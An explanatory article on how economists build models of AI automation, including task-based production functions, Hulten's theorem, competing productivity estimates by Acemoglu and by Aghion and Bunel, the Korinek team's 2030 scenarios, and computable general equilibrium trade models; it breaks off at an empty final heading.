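# Assumptions built into economic models of AI automation

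## How economists put AI into a model of the economy

Economic models of AI automation are sets of equations or computer simulations that economists use to work out how artificial intelligence could affect output, wages and employment. Nobody has yet seen an economy in which machines do most of the office work, so economists write down a simplified economy, add a guess about AI and calculate what follows. The results depend on that guess and on choices the modeller made before adding AI: what counts as a separate piece of work, how much a firm needs one kind of work in order to use another, how quickly people can build more machines, and where new technology comes from.

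The standard design today is the task-based model, in which firms make output from many tasks and each task goes to either workers or machines. A task is a type of work, such as reviewing contracts. The model builds on older, more general tools.

### Inputs, output and prices

A production function is a formula for calculating output from inputs. The simplest kind has two inputs: labour (L), the work people do, and capital (K), the machines, buildings and software. Output is Y = F(K, L). Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles output. They normally treat AI as capital, since somebody has to buy or rent the computers that do the work.

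Output can also rise without more labour or capital, when people find better ways to use what they have. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Economists don't measure it directly. They take the growth of output, subtract what the growth of capital and labour can account for, and call the remainder TFP growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from an economy without AI in which output and capital both grow by 2 percent a year, the labour force grows by 0.33 percent, and national income is split 60 percent to workers and 40 percent to capital. Capital then accounts for 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points of growth and labour for 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.2 points, which leaves 1 point for TFP growth.

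That 60 percent is the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. It has been fairly stable for a long time. *Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018) puts its average across countries and over time at about two-thirds, with a decline in recent decades. A steady labour share and steady growth in output per head are the two "Kaldor facts", named after the economist Nicholas Kaldor. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes them as cornerstones of growth theory. Economists have therefore tended to distrust models that don't reproduce them.

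A market is in equilibrium when, at the current price, buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer. The wage (w) is the price of labour, and the rental rate (r) is the price of using a unit of capital for a year. Most of these models assume perfect competition, meaning that no firm is big enough to set prices, so everything sells for what it costs to make.

Economists call a quantity exogenous if the modeller supplies it, and endogenous if the model's equations determine it. In Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page that accompanies the Korinek model, AI capabilities are exogenous, since visitors enter their own predictions about them. Growth, jobs and unemployment are endogenous, and the page returns the values that those predictions imply. The page cannot show whether high wages would speed up AI development, because the path of AI is an input.

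### Where task-based models came from

Early research on technology and wages did not model tasks. Economists used one production function for the whole economy, in which technology multiplied the quantity or quality of an input, such as skilled labour. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) argue in *Tasks at work* that some of the main conclusions resulted from this approach. In the standard versions, technology that favours skilled workers always raises the real wages of low-skilled workers too, even as inequality grows. But the real wages of less-educated Americans stagnated or fell.

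Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that with the older approach, which uses a single production function, it isn't obvious whether a better computer is like having more capital or like giving its user more hours in the day. In a task-based model, a better computer simply raises the productivity of capital in the tasks that computers already do.

Acemoglu and colleagues use a smartphone to illustrate what they mean by tasks. Somebody has to design the phone, make the chip, battery and camera, assemble the parts, check the quality, keep the inventory, and advertise and ship the phone. For assembly alone, a firm might use craft workers, low-skilled workers, a mix of people and computerised equipment, or robots.

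Nakamura and Zeira credit David Champernowne with the first model of this type, in 1961. Later authors build on the version in Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), which studies inventions that reduce the need for labour but increase the need for capital. These inventions are worth buying only where wages are high enough, so only highly productive countries adopt them, which then widens their lead.

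Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, restate Zeira's model in its barest form. One unit of labour produces one unit of any task. Once somebody has automated the task, one unit of capital does the same. Add up the tasks and the result is a familiar production function,

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

where A stands for productivity and α for the share of tasks that machines do. The same α is capital's share of income. In the long run output per worker grows at g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of A, because extra output pays for extra machines. With g at 1 percent, growth is 1.5 percent a year when machines do a third of the tasks and 3 percent when they do two-thirds. That is a problem for the model as a description of history: two centuries of automation should have pushed up both growth and capital's share, and the Kaldor facts say otherwise.

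*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) brought tasks into the study of jobs. It splits work into routine tasks, which a machine can do by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine tasks, whose rules nobody understands well enough to write down. Its formal model has only these two kinds of task and one exogenous change, the falling price of computers. Five quantities respond: the wage for each kind of work, the amount of computer capital, the ratio of routine to nonroutine input, and the point at which a worker is indifferent between the two kinds of job. Because the model treats computers and people as perfect substitutes in routine work, the routine wage falls one for one with the price of computers, and workers move to nonroutine jobs.

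American data fitted this account reasonably well. Autor and colleagues ranked jobs by their task content in 1960 and found that between 1970 and 1998 the average for routine cognitive work fell by 8.7 percentile points, while the average for nonroutine interactive work, such as managing people, rose by 11.5. Their boundary between routine and nonroutine tasks is now out of date, because machines now do both of their everyday examples of nonroutine tasks, driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque.

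Later models dropped the fixed division between tasks for machines and tasks for people. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor (2011) arranged tasks along a continuum, an idea they took partly from trade theory, and assumed that different workers are relatively better at different tasks. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2018) then added new tasks for people to do. If new tasks appear fast enough to offset those lost to automation, growth and the labour share can both stay steady, which solves the main problem with Zeira's model.

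### The cheaper factor gets the task

In nearly all of these models one rule decides who does what. Say that a worker produces a_L units of some task and a unit of capital produces a_K units. A unit of the task costs w/a_L if a person does it and r/a_K if a machine does. The firm picks whichever is lower, so capital takes the task when

$$\frac{r}{a_K} < \frac{w}{a_L}$$

AI takes over a task it can do only if it costs less than a person doing the same work. Suppose a lawyer costs a firm $400 a day and reviews five contracts, at $80 each, while an AI system costs $700 a day and reviews ten, at $70 each. The firm will use the AI system. If lawyers' pay drops to $300 a day, the lawyer's cost per contract falls to $60 and the firm goes back to the lawyer, even though the AI system is still twice as fast.

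In these models, automation moves a task from a worker to a machine, while augmentation makes the worker better at a task they still do. Either can lower the cost of a contract review by the same amount, but only automation shifts the payment for the review to the machine's owner.

Task-based models differ in how far the division of tasks between capital and people is determined within the model rather than assumed. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) sets an exogenous threshold in each sector. Capital can do any task below the threshold, and only people can do the tasks above it. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) makes the boundary endogenous. It depends on wages and the rental rate, and it moves as firms accumulate data that make capital more productive at particular tasks.

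### An economy with ten tasks

A very small economy is enough to show how tasks combine. It has ten equally important tasks and ten workers, and each worker can produce one unit of any task. Write y₁ to y₁₀ for the amounts of the ten tasks. Output is

$$Y = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Economists call this a CES function, for constant elasticity of substitution. The elasticity, σ, measures how readily buyers or firms switch between tasks when relative prices change. If one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, they use about σ percent more of it relative to the other.

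Set σ at 0.5. The exponent inside the brackets becomes −1 and the formula shrinks to

$$Y = \frac{10}{\frac{1}{y_1}+\frac{1}{y_2}+\cdots+\frac{1}{y_{10}}}$$

which is the harmonic mean of the ten task outputs. With one worker on each task every y equals 1, and so does total output. (Korinek and colleagues scale the weights differently, and their formula would give 10. Only the units change; the percentages come out the same.)

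One worker per task is also the equilibrium. If two workers do the first task and the other eight share the remaining nine, output falls to 0.94. A unit of the overstaffed task then sells for about a fifth of the price of any other, so its workers leave for tasks that pay more. In equilibrium, each worker earns a tenth of output, and the labour share is 100 percent because there are no machines. If machines take over one task at the same cost per unit, a tenth of all spending goes to their owners and the labour share falls to 90 percent.

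The value of σ affects total output when one task grows more than the others. The table gives total output when one task doubles and the other nine stay at one unit each.

| σ | How the tasks relate | Output (was 1) |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | a fixed recipe, with no switching | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | complements | 1.05 |
| 1 | the borderline case, as in Zeira's model | 1.07 |
| 2 | substitutes | 1.08 |
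| infinite | interchangeable | 1.10 |

When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements. More of one is of limited use without more of the others, and the tasks that lag behind are weak links that limit total output. A task that becomes cheaper also takes a smaller share of the budget. At σ = 0.5, if the price of one task halves relative to another, firms use about 41 percent more of it and spend about 29 percent less on it, both relative to the other task. For tiny changes, σ hardly matters unless it is close to 0. In every row of the table but the first, one percent more of a single task adds about a tenth of a percent to output. This is an instance of Hulten's theorem, which many AI estimates use as a shortcut. With a fixed recipe, the extra one percent adds practically nothing because the other nine tasks have not grown.

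People and machines are perfect substitutes within any one task. Jones and Tonetti stress that this substitution occurs within tasks, while the tasks themselves complement one another. A machine can entirely replace the person who reviews contracts and so raise the value of the person who negotiates them.

The value 0.5 rests on less evidence than its frequent use suggests. Korinek and colleagues take it from Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2022 work and trace it back to Anders Humlum's 2019 estimate for three broad groups of occupations. Switching between three large groups of workers is quite different from switching between tasks such as reviewing contracts and taking a patient's history. Published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Nakamura and Zeira need a value above 1 because producers in their model would otherwise have no use for new tasks.

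### Three other kinds of model

A computable general equilibrium (CGE) model represents many industries or countries that buy from one another, and a computer searches for the prices at which supply equals demand in every market at the same time. Modellers usually represent AI by assuming a productivity gain in particular industries, then calculate how that gain spreads through prices and trade.

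An agent-based model simulates individual workers and firms that each follow their own rules, and it does not require markets to clear. Axtell and Farmer (2025) review the method in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance* and show how economists can use it to relax the assumptions of standard models.

In a takeoff model, AI progress, automation and investment feed back into further AI progress, so the model determines the pace of AI progress rather than taking it as given. Korinek and colleagues cite Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model and a 2025 model by Ege Erdil and colleagues as benchmarks for this kind of growth acceleration.

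### What the modeller has to decide

Whichever kind they choose, economists have to settle the same questions before they can put AI into the model.

- Which tasks exist? The small economy above has ten and will never have an eleventh. Acemoglu and Restrepo let new ones appear.
- How do the tasks combine? Here the CES formula does it, with σ at 0.5 however much the economy changes.
- How does AI improve? The modeller can write down a path for it in advance, or make it depend on something inside the model, such as data or investment.
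- What supplies the labour and the capital? The example has ten workers and, so far, no machines. The baseline version of *Data-Driven Automation* keeps both factors constant, while Korinek and colleagues let the stock of capital grow when its return rises.
- Who does the research? In the ten-task economy nobody does. If AI can do it, then better AI may produce better AI, and the modeller has to decide whether to let that loop run.

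## Growth as the share of tasks affected times the cost saved

Economists often estimate how much AI will raise productivity by multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the percentage it saves on the cost of that work. If AI affects tasks worth 5 percent of GDP (the total value of what a country produces in a year) and makes them 20 percent cheaper, total factor productivity rises by about 1 percent. Published estimates using this formula range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to more than one, because economists disagree about the numbers to put into it.

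### Hulten's theorem

The formula comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For a small improvement in technology,

$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \approx \sum_i s_i \, \Delta \ln a_i$$

where s_i is task i's share of GDP and Δ ln a_i is the rise in productivity at that task, or equally the fall in its unit cost. The changes are in natural logarithms. Economists multiply them by 100 and call the result log points. A small change is about the same in log points as in percent, while a doubling is 69 log points.

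An economist can use the formula without knowing the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) or whether AI replaces workers or helps them. When a task becomes cheaper, workers move to other tasks, prices change and firms reorganise, but the theorem allows the economist to ignore these adjustments if the economy is efficient and the change is small.

In an efficient economy, competition has already put every worker where they add the most value, so moving one more worker from task A to task B would gain about as much in B as it lost in A. This is still nearly true after a small improvement, so moving workers adds almost nothing to the direct gain. In the economy with ten tasks, ten workers and σ at 0.5, a 1 percent rise in productivity on the first task raises output by 0.0991 percent if everyone stays put and by 0.0993 percent if workers move to where they now add the most value. The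 effect of moving workers is no longer negligible when productivity on that task doubles, since output then rises by 5.3 percent if everyone stays put and by 6.1 percent if workers move.

### Acemoglu's estimate

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2024) uses the theorem to estimate how much AI would add to American productivity over ten years. It began as a working paper and later appeared in the 2025 volume of *Economic Policy*. The published estimate is the product of four numbers.

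The first factor is the share of work exposed to AI, which Acemoglu puts at 20 percent. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had used GPT-4 to rate some 19,000 tasks from the US government's descriptions of occupations by how much of each task AI and software built on it could do. The ratings are in steps of 25 points. Acemoglu counted only tasks rated above 50 percent, grouped them into occupations and weighted each occupation by its share of total wages.

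Exposed work is not worth automating if the system would cost more than it saves. Maja Svanberg and colleagues estimated that firms could profitably use computer vision, software that interprets images, for 23 percent of the tasks exposed to it. Acemoglu had no such figure for other kinds of AI, so he applied this one to all of them, which he admits is "not an innocuous step". Multiplying the exposed share of the economy, 0.20, by 0.23 leaves 4.6 percent.

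Acemoglu estimated the cost saving by averaging the results of two studies. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that office workers given ChatGPT finished writing tasks, such as press releases, 40 percent faster. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer service staff given an AI assistant handled queries about 14 percent faster. The average, 27 percent, is a saving on labour only. Labour makes up 53.5 percent of costs in the industries concerned, so the saving on total cost is 14.4 percent.

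$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 \approx 0.0066$$

After ten years, TFP would be 0.66 percent higher than without AI, which is about 0.064 percentage points of extra growth a year. An early draft put the ten-year gain at 0.71 percent. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cautioned that the 0.71 percent was a total for the decade, and added that 0.71 percentage points a year would have been a plausible estimate.

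Acemoglu regards 0.66 percent as an upper bound. He expects smaller savings on tasks that are hard for AI to learn because success is difficult to measure, such as advising or hiring. He classes 27 percent of the exposed work as hard and assumes a labour saving of 7 percent there, which lowers the total to 0.53 percent. He got the 7 percent by halving the customer service result, and no experiment supports it. He also argues that adoption will be slow, citing a finding that fewer than 1.5 percent of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019. That evidence is now old. Korinek and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms were using AI in late 2025.

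GDP rises by more than TFP because a more productive economy builds more capital. If the capital stock grows in step with output, Acemoglu's two estimates become GDP gains of 0.93 and 1.16 percent over the decade. A larger investment response raises them to 1.4 and 1.56 percent.

### Ten times as much from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, applied Acemoglu's formula to their own reading of the evidence and estimated growth of 0.68 percentage points a year.

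| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Share of that worth automating | 0.23 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saved | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 0.535 | 0.57 | 1.1 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

None of these changes looks extreme by itself, but their effects multiply. The largest change is in exposure. Aghion and Bunel took their 60 percent figure from Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated the abilities that jobs require instead of the tasks in them. Aghion and Bunel assume that the share of GDP would be similar to this figure, which is not itself a share of GDP.

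Their second input also starts from Svanberg's 23 percent. They point out that this figure holds at current costs, so keeping it for a decade assumes that AI won't get any cheaper to use. Another study had found the cost of computing falling by 22 percent a year, and at that rate about half of the exposed tasks become worth automating within ten years. Acemoglu replies that computing is only part of the cost, since firms also pay for programmers and data. In an alternative case where the total cost falls by 10 percent a year, his TFP gain rises to about 0.9 percent.

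To estimate the labour saving, Aghion and Bunel include an experiment that Acemoglu left out of his main estimate. In it, programmers with an AI coding assistant built a web server 55.8 percent faster. Aghion and Bunel also note that the customer service staff's gain kept growing, reaching about 25 percent after three months. The 0.57 is Acemoglu's figure from the draft.

If they use the lowest value they consider reasonable for every input, they get 0.07 percentage points a year, the same as Acemoglu's draft. The highest values give 1.24. As a check, they compare AI with earlier technologies. A boost like the one Europe got from electricity in the 1920s would add 1.3 points a year, and one like the boost the US got from computers and the internet around 2000 would add 0.8.

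Acemoglu's fixed 23 percent is hard to defend over ten years, but Aghion and Bunel's 40 percent saving is also generous when the share of exposed tasks has tripled. This is because the experiments tested AI on work it was already good at, while much of the additional 40 percent of the economy is work that a stricter measure of exposure had left out.

The same ratings can lead to very different estimates. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also uses Acemoglu's framework and draws on Eloundou's ratings, but finds about 42 percent of jobs exposed. It counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least 50 percent of its activities, whereas Acemoglu required more than 50 percent of a task. Because the ratings go up in steps of 25, a good part of the gap may come from whether a rating of exactly 50 counts.

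The saving per task is just as uncertain. *AI Economics* (2026), a post on a personal blog, compares Acemoglu's inputs with those in a January 2026 estimate by Anthropic, which was based on people's conversations with its model Claude. Both estimates cover about a fifth of the wage bill. But people worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI in the experiments Acemoglu used, while the conversations implied speed-ups of 9 to 12 times. Anthropic also didn't test whether AI was worth paying for, on the grounds that people who already use it must think it is. It estimated a gain of 1.8 percentage points of growth a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 after adjusting for tasks where Claude fails and for new bottlenecks elsewhere.

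### Three scenarios for 2030

The most developed recent version is the model Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026. They calculate what different input values would imply for the American economy by the start of 2030, but don't assign probabilities to the results.

Their model separates what AI can do from how much people use it. Every task consists of many instances, such as single contract reviews, and firms may use AI for some of them and not for others. Five inputs come from outside the model:

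- the share of paid human work that AI can affect (m);
- the share of instances of that work that people or firms actually do with AI (d);
- the productivity gain on each of those instances, in logs (a);
- the share of AI use that replaces the worker instead of helping them;
- the number of new tasks for people that appear for each task automated.

Only the first three enter the formula for TFP. The labour share, 0.6, converts a share of wages into a share of GDP:

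$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \approx 0.6 \times m \times d \times a$$

In the middle scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of work, and people use it for 40 percent of that. Each use lowers the log of cost by 0.45, which makes the work about 57 percent more productive. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or roughly 3 percent. The exact solution of the model is 0.029.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
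|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI can affect | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Share of that done with AI | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Productivity gain (log) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| TFP, relative to no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, relative to no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 (2.0% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
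| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14 percent of work and people used it for a tenth of that. Both shares then rise along S-shaped curves. Korinek and colleagues leave out robots and let AI affect only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of workers.

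The modest scenario adds about as much TFP as Acemoglu's estimate, but in less than half the time. The extreme scenario adds nearly twenty times as much because all three inputs are larger. Compared with the modest scenario, AI can affect 2.5 times as much work, people use it for three times as large a share of that work, and the gain per use is 2.7 times as big.

GDP rises by much more than TFP in each case, mainly because AI makes it worthwhile to build more capital. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than without AI, and this accounts for well over half of the GDP gain.

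The formula gives the same result whether AI replaces workers or helps them, but the difference strongly affects who gets the money. Automation shifts the whole payment for a task to the machine's owner, even when the saving is tiny, so the labour share falls furthest in the extreme scenario, where machines do 90 percent of AI-assisted work on their own. In that scenario, GDP is a third higher, but total labour income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI.

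The formula also leaves out unemployment. Korinek and colleagues model it separately, with displaced office workers looking for other jobs. Because changing occupation is hard, a search for a different kind of job counts only 17 percent as much as a search in the worker's old field in normal times, and an assumed 4 percent as much in the extreme scenario. Pay in cognitive jobs also adjusts slowly, closing half the gap to its market-clearing level each year. The unemployment result depends heavily on this slow adjustment. In the extreme scenario, 17.9 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed and cognitive pay is 11.5 percent below its path without AI. If pay adjusted at once, only 2.6 percent would be unemployed, but cognitive pay would be 42 percent lower.

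The 2030 inputs are assumptions, and people disagree widely about them. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and fed the answers into the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher. But about 30 percent thought AI would not speed up even the tasks that suit it, and 49 percent thought such tasks would take half as long or less. Anthropic reports that some economists who reviewed the model saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one was already too low given the data.

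### Testing the formula on ten tasks

Hulten's theorem holds for small changes, and AI may bring large ones. The ten-task economy shows how quickly the formula goes wrong. Each task starts with a tenth of all spending, so the formula multiplies any productivity gain in one task by 0.1. The exact answer lets workers move to wherever they are worth most. When one task becomes a times as productive and σ is 0.5, output is

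$$Y = \left(0.9 + 0.1\, a^{-1/2}\right)^{-2}$$

| Productivity of one task | Formula (log points) | Exact (log points) | Exact rise in output | Task's share of spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.9% | 9.6% |
| × 2 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| × 10 | 23.0 | 14.2 | 15% | 3.4% |
| × 100 | 46.1 | 18.9 | 21% | 1.1% |
| the task is free | no limit | 21.1 | 23% | 0% |

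The formula is almost exact for a 10 percent improvement and one log point too high for a doubling, and the error grows with larger improvements. Even if the task becomes free, output can rise by at most 23 percent, because people still have to do the other nine tasks, but the formula's estimate keeps rising as the task's cost falls toward zero.

This happens because the task's share of spending shrinks as the task gets cheaper, as the last column shows, so each further improvement matters less. The formula holds the share at 10 percent throughout. That would be correct if σ were 1, since a price cut would then leave spending shares unchanged, and anyone who applies the formula to a large change is in effect assuming that σ is 1. If σ were 2, the formula would instead understate the gain. Doubling the productivity of one task would raise output by 9.5 log points, while the formula gives 6.9.

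This hardly affects Acemoglu's estimate, because a 14 percent saving on under 5 percent of the economy is a small change. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the formula gives 0.144, a gain of 15.5 percent, compared with 13.4 percent in the full solution. They correct this two-point error, but it is minor compared with the tenfold gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's.

### What the estimates leave out

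Besides holding spending shares fixed, the simple calculation assumes that after ten years of AI the economy still makes the same products from the same tasks, and that research goes on as before. In *contra acemoglu on ai*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that Acemoglu's figure is small because he left out the channels through which AI could matter most.

In Acemoglu's model, AI can take over tasks from people, make people better at the tasks they keep, improve machines in tasks that machines already do (which he calls the deepening of automation), and create new tasks. His estimate covers only the first two. He also discusses the possibility that AI changes how science works, but leaves it out of the estimate.

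On deepening, Acemoglu says generative AI affects different tasks from those robots and earlier software took over. He points to a negative correlation between a job's exposure to AI and its exposure to robots. Tabarrok answers that the technology behind chatbots already helps control robots and detect credit card fraud. He adds that the second industrial revolution was mostly deepening, since electricity, machine tools and cheap steel improved work machines were already doing.

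Tabarrok has the stronger argument. A correlation across jobs shows where AI is likely to replace or help people, but reveals little about whether it can improve existing software. Jones and Tonetti give another reason to take deepening seriously. When automation proceeds gradually, firms switch a task from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. Any gain must come later, as the machine gets cheaper or better at the task. Korinek and colleagues allow for this in tasks that AI takes over, but they too leave out improvements in tasks that machines were doing before 2024, and concede that the omission could be important.

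Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could be worth more than all the savings on existing ones. He leaves new tasks out of his estimate because they are hard to measure, the AI industry is concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data, and good new tasks may need new institutions and regulations. Tabarrok overlooks these reasons and instead attacks the argument that some new tasks will do harm. Acemoglu does make that argument, using a study of social media to suggest that manipulative uses of AI could add 2 percent to GDP while lowering welfare by the equivalent of 0.72 percent, but neither number enters his productivity estimate. His case for excluding new tasks rests on a forecast of what AI companies will choose to build, so readers who expect them to build something else have no reason to accept it.

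Scientific advances from AI get the least attention in these models. Acemoglu leaves them out, and wrote in 2024 that large-scale advances did not seem likely within ten years. Tabarrok thinks they are probably the largest channel for growth, because better research tools can lead to still better ones. Aghion and Bunel also leave them out, and say that their estimate of 0.68 points a year may therefore be a lower bound. Korinek and colleagues include research but find that it adds little by 2030. In their model, users can account for gains from AI improving itself only through the productivity input they choose.

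Tabarrok also objects to measuring AI once and using the result for a decade. He writes that a 2018 estimate of exposure would hardly have included graphic design or creative writing, which were near the top of the list a few years later. Acemoglu's estimate of the cost saving relies on experiments from 2023 or earlier, and the one on office writing used ChatGPT-3.5. Tabarrok says he would have thought the paper pretty good under a narrower title, "Cost Savings From Extensive-Margin AI Automation".

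## General equilibrium models with many sectors and countries

Hulten's theorem gives one total for the whole economy. Governments also want to know which industries will lose workers, and whether a country that hardly uses AI gains when its trading partners adopt it. Economists answer these questions with computable general equilibrium (CGE) models, which cover many industries and often many countries.

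### The table and the elasticities

A CGE model starts from an input–output table, which records who bought what from whom in one year. This one describes an invented country with two industries, and its figures are in billions of dollars.

| | Bought by services firms | Bought by manufacturers | Bought by households | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 10 | 20 | 70 | 100 |
| Manufactured goods | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
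| Labour | 60 | 30 | | 90 |
| Capital | 20 | 20 | | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 130 | |

The first column lists the costs of services firms: 20 for things they buy from other firms, 60 for wages and 20 for capital. The first row lists their sales. Wages and capital income add up to 130, which is both GDP and total household spending.

Real tables are far larger. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2019 table from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The table covers 45 industries in each of 76 countries. Before adding AI, modellers calibrate the model, which means choosing the spending shares in its equations so that it reproduces the table exactly. But a table for one year records only one set of prices, so modellers can't use it to work out how buyers would react to different ones. They have to take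 the elasticities from other research.

These models also need several elasticities of substitution, because they nest production functions inside one another. In the OECD model, a Turkish carmaker combines labour and capital with a bundle of purchased inputs, such as metals, plastics and business services. The metals come from Türkiye, China, the United States and elsewhere. A carmaker can't easily replace steel with plastic, so the elasticity between the products of different industries is below 1. Replacing Turkish steel with Chinese steel is easier, so the elasticity between countries (the Armington elasticity) is higher. Filippucci and colleagues use values that Lorenzo Caliendo and Fernando Parro estimated from the effects of tariff changes.

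The equations for firms and households leave some quantities undetermined, so the modeller adds closure rules to settle them. For labour, the modeller can fix the number of people in work and let the wage adjust, or fix the wage and let employment adjust. If employment is fixed, no AI shock in the model can cause unemployment, whatever its size. A common rule for saving is that households save a constant share of their income and firms invest exactly that amount. For trade, the modeller can fix the gap between exports and imports and let prices adjust to maintain it.

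### One AI shock, from costs to wages

Suppose AI lets the services firms in the table produce the same output with 10 percent less labour and capital. Labour and capital make up 80 percent of their costs, so their unit cost falls by 8 percent. Services firms also buy from one another, and manufacturers buy from them, so input costs fall in both sectors. If wages, the cost of capital and the mix of inputs stay the same, services become 9.2 percent cheaper and manufactured goods 2.6 percent cheaper, even though no manufacturer uses AI. Households can buy their old basket for 122 instead of 130.

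Buyers then respond to the new prices. This is easier to follow without capital or purchases between firms. Take two sectors that each start with half of all spending and 50 of the country's 100 workers, and set σ between them at 0.5. AI doubles productivity in the first sector. Workers can change jobs, so both sectors pay the same wage, and the first sector's product now costs half as much as the other's. As in the ten-task economy, people then buy 41 percent more of it relative to the other product, and its share of spending falls, here from 50 to 41 percent. Total output becomes

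$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2^{-1/2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{-2} \approx 1.37$$

times its old level, and the real wage rises by the same 37 percent. About nine workers leave the sector that AI improved. It still produces 66 percent more, while the other sector produces 17 percent more because it has more staff.

Everybody gains here because workers can move between sectors. If they could not, output would still rise by 33 percent, but the wage would fall by 11 percent in the sector that AI improved and rise by 78 percent in the other.

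The same arithmetic applies to two countries, since few workers cross borders. In a simple example, one country makes all the services, another makes all the goods, and people in both buy the same mix. AI then doubles productivity in the services country.

| σ between services and goods | World output | Income of the services country | Income of the goods country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +33% | −11% | +78% |
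| 1 | +41% | +41% | +41% |
| 2 | +46% | +71% | +21% |
| 5 | +48% | +88% | +8% |

At σ = 0.5, the country with the better technology becomes poorer because its terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports, fall by three-quarters. A result this extreme is unlikely in practice, since most exporters compete with countries that sell similar products, which raises the elasticity. But the table shows why economists can't tell which country gains from AI just by looking at which one uses it most.

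### Where the AI gain comes from

In the OECD model, Filippucci and colleagues calculate the productivity gains from AI outside the trade model and then feed them into it. They adapt Acemoglu's formula to calculate a TFP increase for every industry in every country from three inputs: a 30 percent gain on each task, averaged from three sets of experimental results; the share of the industry's tasks that AI can speed up; and the expected rise in the share of firms using AI in their core business.

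In the central scenario, AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did, and adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in real income per head over ten years, depending on the country. The gain is 0.03 to 0.4 points in a scenario with slower adoption and less capable AI, and 0.2 to 1.2 points in one with faster adoption. Switzerland, Luxembourg and the United States are near the top of the range because finance, IT and professional services make up a large share of their economies, while Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom.

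The adoption figures for India and China, the two largest countries, are unreliable. Filippucci and colleagues estimate statistically that current core use of AI in India is about 0.04 percent of firms. Several informal surveys put adoption in both countries about 50 percent above the American level, which would mean 9.3 percent. Filippucci and colleagues use the higher figure in most of their discussion, though it is more than 200 times their statistical estimate for India. Adoption is an input to the trade model, so an error of that size would carry through to the results.

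In the World Trade Organization (WTO) simulations for the *World Trade Report 2025*, AI services are an industry with its own workers, capital and suppliers. Productivity rises because other industries buy these services to do tasks that people used to do. AI also makes trade cheaper, for example by speeding up customs clearance. *The long-run impact of digitalization on trade patterns* (Bekkers, Kalachyhin and Teh, 2025) had used a simpler version in which AI only raises productivity growth. Modelling AI as a separate industry makes it possible to estimate effects on the industries that supply it. In the simulations, by 2040, world output of electronic equipment is up to 40 percent higher than without AI, and output of electricity is up to 21 percent higher.

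In *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth*, Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues (2025) model four scenarios in which world GDP is 12 to 13 percent higher in 2040 than it would be without AI, or about 0.8 percentage points of extra growth a year. Trade is 34 to 37 percent higher, which they round up to a "40 by 40" effect. A year earlier, the WTO had projected a 14 percent rise in trade by 2040. The WTO attributes the difference to new channels through which trade costs fall, faster productivity growth and an AI industry that sells a lot across borders. Much of the increase in the projection therefore comes from changes to the model, since none of these is a new measurement of AI's effect on trade.

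### Gains that cross borders

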